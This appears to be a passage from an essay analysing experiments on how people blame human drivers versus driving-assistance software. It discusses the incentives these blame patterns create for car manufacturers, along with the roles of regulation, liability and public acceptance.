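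After a needless swerve, people blame whoever swerved, and it makes little difference whether that was a human or a machine. The 2018 version supports this with the first study, in which 786 participants gave average blame ratings of 53.4 for humans and 49.8 for machines, a difference that is not statistically significant. But these averages evidently mix the party that swerved with the party that did nothing wrong. A fairer comparison from the same study still supports the conclusion, with averages of 86.9 for a human who swerved needlessly and 83.9 for a machine that did the same.

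When both the driver and the software fail to act, people blame the software much less than when it drives alone. Software that drives alone and kills the man gets a blame score of 75.6, compared with 48.5 if Hank was driving and the software only failed to correct him. Hank's score changes little, from 75.7 when he drives an ordinary car to 72.8 when the software could have saved the man.

In the first study, people blamed a program less when it shared the car with a human, whichever of them was driving. Its blame score was 53.4 or 57.2 with a human partner, compared with about 68 when its partner was another program. The study also provides evidence against the explanation that software gets less blame because it is only a backup. When two humans shared the car, people blamed the one who was driving and the one who could override him almost equally (73.5 and 74.0). Participants also rated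 humans and machines as equally competent, so they weren't excusing the software for being less able.

Some details of the story may have increased the effect. Hank sees the man, knows the next lane is clear and still decides not to use it, which is much worse than glancing at a shop sign. Part of the manufacturer's 48.5 may also be blame for the failed brakes, which would leave even less for the software. Even when Hank drives an ordinary car, its maker scores 36.3 when the brakes fail and only 17.6 when they do not.

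### A large effect that shrank

A third study replaced the clear mistakes with a dilemma in which the car would hit either five pedestrians or one. The 2018 version analysed 586 people who read about shared control and reported no difference in blame between human and machine drivers. The 2020 version analysed 389 of those people and reported that they blamed the human 3.6 points more.

The two versions disagree less than they appear to. In the 2018 averages, people already blamed the human about 3.7 points more than the machine when both had failed to save the five. Awad and colleagues first used a strict significance threshold and a model that split the effect between the two driving roles. For the later version, they left out participants who had rated the car's programmer and used a simpler model. The effect in dilemmas is probably real but small, and average blame never exceeded 42 points,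 perhaps because people did not regard either choice as a plain mistake.

Two later studies presented the missed intervention as a realistic news article. In one, 375 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, the online platform also used in the earlier studies, blamed the human 10.7 points more than the machine, down from about 17 points in the first two studies. In the other, YouGov repeated the study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap was only 2.6 points.

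Awad and Levine present this as a successful replication and add that 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more. The direction of the effect held up, but the groups are not 40 separate confirmations, because the same person can be a woman, a Republican and a parent. The size of the effect matters more than its direction for predicting how the public will react. The last two studies used the same materials, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 probably reflects who took part, and the representative sample is much closer to a jury than the Mechanical Turk sample is.

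### Why blame could make cars intervene too rarely

When Hank is driving, software that wrongly swerves gets a blame score of 78.2, compared with 48.5 for software that wrongly does nothing. A manufacturer that wanted to minimise blame would therefore have a reason to let some avoidable crashes happen.

Let p be the probability that someone dies if the car stays in its lane, and q the probability that someone dies if it swerves. To minimise deaths, the car should swerve whenever p is greater than q. To minimise blame, it should swerve only when 48.5p is greater than 78.2q, that is, when p is more than about 1.6 times q. If swerving has a 10 per cent chance of killing someone, a manufacturer minimising blame would keep the car in its lane until the risk of staying there reached about 16 per cent. When that risk is between 10 and 16 per cent, the manufacturer would be accepting more deaths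 on average in order to reduce blame.

The figure of 1.6 is rough, because a rating of 80 does not cost a company exactly twice as much as a rating of 40. It may also be too high. Participants in the representative sample gave the software about 67 for a missed intervention. They did not rate false interventions, but if they had also given those 78, the ratio would be about 1.2.

On the other hand, participants knew that the software could have saved the man. After a real crash, the police may record only that the driver failed to brake, and the victim's family may never learn that the car had a system that should have acted. A car that swerves into a pedestrian is much harder to overlook. The incentive to hold back could therefore be stronger than the ratings suggest.

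When the software makes the first mistake and Hank fails to correct it, his blame score is 70.2 and the software's is 59.5. When the software swerves and Hank has no chance to respond, his score is only 24.0. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to offer an override even if drivers cannot use it in time, because it could shift blame to the driver. The 42 drivers in Hesse's experiment, for example, all reacted too late to a false swerve. Awad and Levine fear that drivers might likewise learn not to correct a machine's mistake so that the blame stays with the machine.

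### What pushes manufacturers the other way

Contrary to what this argument predicts, manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking before any law required it. One reason is that a needless stop seldom kills anybody. With q close to zero, even a manufacturer that cares only about blame should let the car brake on fairly weak evidence. A swerve into another lane is more dangerous, so fear of blame should discourage automatic swerves much more than automatic braking.

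Mandates also limit how far a manufacturer can avoid blame by making its cars intervene less. A car that rarely braked would fail the tests in the American standard once it applies, and European law already requires both emergency braking and drift correction. But the same regulators recall cars that brake without reason, which gives manufacturers another reason to avoid false interventions. No such law requires emergency steering, so a manufacturer that fears blame can leave it out.

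Safety ratings can reward interventions that the law does not require. IIHS plans to add features that address risky driving, such as speed assistance and alcohol detection, to the criteria for its safety awards. This would give manufacturers that want an award a reason to fit these features, whatever the public thinks about blame.

Liability is harder to predict from the experiments. In many American states, juries divide fault between the parties by percentage. If jurors divided it in proportion to the ratings in the second study, the manufacturer would bear 40 per cent of the fault for a missed intervention (48.5 of 121.3 points). On damages of $10 million, it would pay $4 million, compared with $5 million if jurors blamed both parties equally. With the ratings from the representative sample, it would pay about $4.9 million.

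Jurors also hear more than a one-page story. An expert witness can show them that a rival's car would have avoided the crash, and a judge can tell them what the law expects of a manufacturer. Awad and Levine accept that such measures help but think bias will still influence verdicts. They therefore want national safety standards instead of leaving courts to set them case by case. They point out that before the 1960s American manufacturers largely escaped liability when a crash injured a car's occupants, because people blamed the driver. Only regulation, they say, made the companies design cars that protect people in a crash.

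The history is a good argument for standards, but the 2.6-point gap adds little to it. A better reason is that a standard can require cars to brake for pedestrians before anyone is hit, while courts act only after somebody has died, and only if somebody sues.

Publicity about real crashes may matter more than any of these averages. After a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, although investigators found no evidence for it. Awad and Levine acknowledge that emotional details, opinion columns and community leaders will influence how people respond to an actual crash. If the first widely publicised death from emergency steering is that of a child on a pavement, the public may turn against the technology no matter how many lives it has saved.

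### Does acceptance make an intervention permissible?

A driver who understands a speed cap and chooses to switch it on can hardly complain that it violates his autonomy. But he cannot consent for his neighbour, and the 52 per cent who accept a cap cannot waive the objections of the other 48. A majority may still be entitled to require a cap by law, but it needs a reason besides its own willingness to accept one.

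Drivers' refusal to accept an intervention is an even weaker argument against it when other people bear the risk. The AAA figures cover only drivers, fewer than half of whom support speed cameras on residential streets. Their opposition does not give them a right to drive past someone's house at 40 mph, because pedestrians have at least as much at stake.

Acceptance matters mainly because it limits what a system can achieve in practice. A speed warning that 86 per cent of drivers keep switched off will save few lives, however strong the ethical case for it. Lawmakers can make the system harder to switch off or less annoying. The surveys suggest that drivers would resist the second approach less, with a margin above the speed limit or a cheaper insurance premium.

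How people assign blame is no better as a moral guide. They may be right to judge Hank harshly, since he saw the man and chose not to swerve, whereas software cannot feel guilt or deserve punishment. But people also gave the company a low blame score, and a company can be responsible for what it sells.

A manufacturer that designed its cars to avoid blame would sometimes do the right thing. It would not steer a car back into a pedestrian to save the driver's three friends, because people would blame it heavily for her death. But it would have little reason to stop a driver from overtaking on a blind crest while his friends beg him not to, because if they died, most people would blame the driver.
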